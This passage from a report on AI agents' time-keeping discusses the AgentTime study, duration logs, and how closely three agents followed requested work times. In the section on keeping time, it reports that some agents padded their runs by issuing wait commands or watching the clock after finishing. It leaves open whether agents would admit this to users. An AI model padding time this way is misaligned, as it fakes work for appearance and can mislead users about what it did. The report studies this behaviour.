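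A more targeted form of the same advice is to give the agent a list of how long the project's slow commands take. Monperrus's example is telling the agent that starting the system takes about two minutes. Slow commands account for much of an agent's working time, so with this list it would have the right durations for the largest items in its estimate. It would still have to guess how often it will run each command.

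Monperrus calls a log of past durations the only lasting fix for the estimates. The harness records each task and how long it took, then shows the agent the most recent entries before the next forecast. New entries keep the log current as models get faster, and the times are the agent's own instead of a person's. Some indirect evidence supports this approach. Buehler and colleagues removed their participants' bias by making them connect past projects to the current one, and a realistic worked example improved models' token forecasts. But in Anthropic's test, ten worked examples barely improved Claude's estimates of developers' working time.

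For some agents, a log of run times would be useful even if the model ignored it. A program could show the user the median of the last few runs, which would have predicted Sol's half-hour ProgramBench runs well. To be of much use, the log would have to exclude the time spent waiting for the user, which takes up most of a session, and start again with each new model.

### Setting the time instead of asking for it

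A user who mainly wants to know when the agent will be done can also tell it in advance how long to work. To test whether agents comply, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added the words "Please work on this task for a full" and a number of minutes or hours to each AgentTime task. Each agent did every task three times, usually with each requested time four times as long as the one before, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The shortest time was often too little for the task and the longest more than enough. Agents were only forced to stop by a hidden cutoff at twice the task's longest requested time, which ended 41 of the 1,991 runs.

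| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Stopped earlier than that | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Finished later than that | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Deviation from the requested time | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Deviation of the agent's own forecasts | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

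Astra's record is even better than its 63% on-time rate makes it look, because most of its misses were small overruns on the shortest requests. A 75-second run counts as on time only if it ends within about four seconds of the target, and a single step can take longer than four seconds. Sol was late on 91% of the shortest requests but on time for 64% of the longest.

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long the researchers asked it to work. It usually ran over the shortest requested time and stopped about a third of the way through the longest. The requested time had more effect on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation problem, Fable worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

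These results are evidence against the simplest form of Monperrus's argument. If overestimating the work made agents stop early, Sol should have stopped early most often, because its forecasts were about three times too long. Fable's forecasts were only 1.3 times too long on average, yet it stopped early four times as often as Sol. With only three agents, though, other differences between them could hide an effect. Stopping when a task is finished also differs from leaving half of it undone.

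Fable ran in Claude Code and the other two in Codex, so the harness might have caused the difference. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore swapped the harnesses for Fable and Astra on 34 tasks. Fable was on time in 5% of runs in Claude Code and 1% in Codex. Astra was on time in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 61% in Codex.

Astra finished on time much less often in Claude Code, but all its misses there were overruns, and its deviation rose only from 1.1 to 1.3. The researchers also measured how steeply each agent's runtime rose with the requested time for the same task, on a scale where 1 means that doubling the request doubles the runtime. Astra scored about 0.7 higher than Fable in either harness, while changing the harness moved each model by only about 0.15, so the model accounts for most of the gap. Part of Astra's drop in on-time runs may be due to the provider rather than the harness,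 because the swapped runs went through a different one. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through that provider, the number on time fell from 12 to 7.

Following a requested duration is a different skill from forecasting. To work for an hour, an agent needs to read a clock, keep going and stop when the hour is up. To forecast its natural runtime, it has to know when it would consider the task finished, which depends on problems it hasn't met yet. This is how Astra can miss its own forecasts by a typical factor of 2.9 but requested times by a factor of only 1.2. Setting a time is therefore much more reliable than asking for an estimate with Astra, but not with Fable, which misses requested times by about as much as its own forecasts.

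Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that the ability comes from training that rewards agents for following such instructions. If so, other developers could add it. The two cite *Timely Machine*, in which Ma and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for using all of a time budget, though those budgets were only seconds long.

### Keeping time without using it

An agent can finish on time by doing nothing for the last half hour. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of on-time runs, leaving out the exam questions, to see what the agents did towards the end. They counted an agent as working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or if a necessary job was still running.

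Of Astra's 49 runs, 11 met this standard and 24 went over earlier work again. In the other 14, Astra seemed to have finished and then ran a command that makes the computer wait. Sol did the same in 3 of 13 runs. Fable did real work to the end in all four of its on-time runs, perhaps because it is on time mainly when the task happens to need that long. But Fable also padded its time on one exam question, where it had its answer after about 20 of the requested 75 seconds and then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

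Going over earlier work may catch mistakes, so those 24 runs weren't necessarily wasted, but the scores suggest that the extra time seldom helped. Each task's longest requested time was typically 16 times its shortest, yet the score was the same for 62% to 64% of tasks and higher for only 23% to 25%, which leaves roughly 13% where it was lower. The agents did each task only once at each length, so some of the rises and falls are presumably luck. The difference between the two, about ten percentage points, is therefore a better guide to how often the extra time helped than the rises alone.

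Some tasks also left little room for improvement. Astra answered 96% of one set of science questions correctly across all three requests, so more time could hardly raise its score. Similarly, when Product Compass varied Fable 5's reasoning effort, every setting solved the same problems, and the extra seconds went into checking and caveats.

On longer jobs, stopping early can make the result worse. On one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when the researchers asked it to work for 15 minutes and 100% when they asked for an hour. A fixed duration therefore makes most sense for work that can keep improving, such as optimisation, or for a job that the agent tends to leave half done. For a question with a single answer, the user is better off letting the agent stop when it has one.

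Telling an agent to work for "a full" hour may itself encourage padding, because an agent that finishes early can comply only by finding something else to do or waiting. A user could instead ask the agent to work for at most an hour and report how it spent the time. AgentTime tested only one wording, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave open whether agents would tell the user they had finished early or slept.
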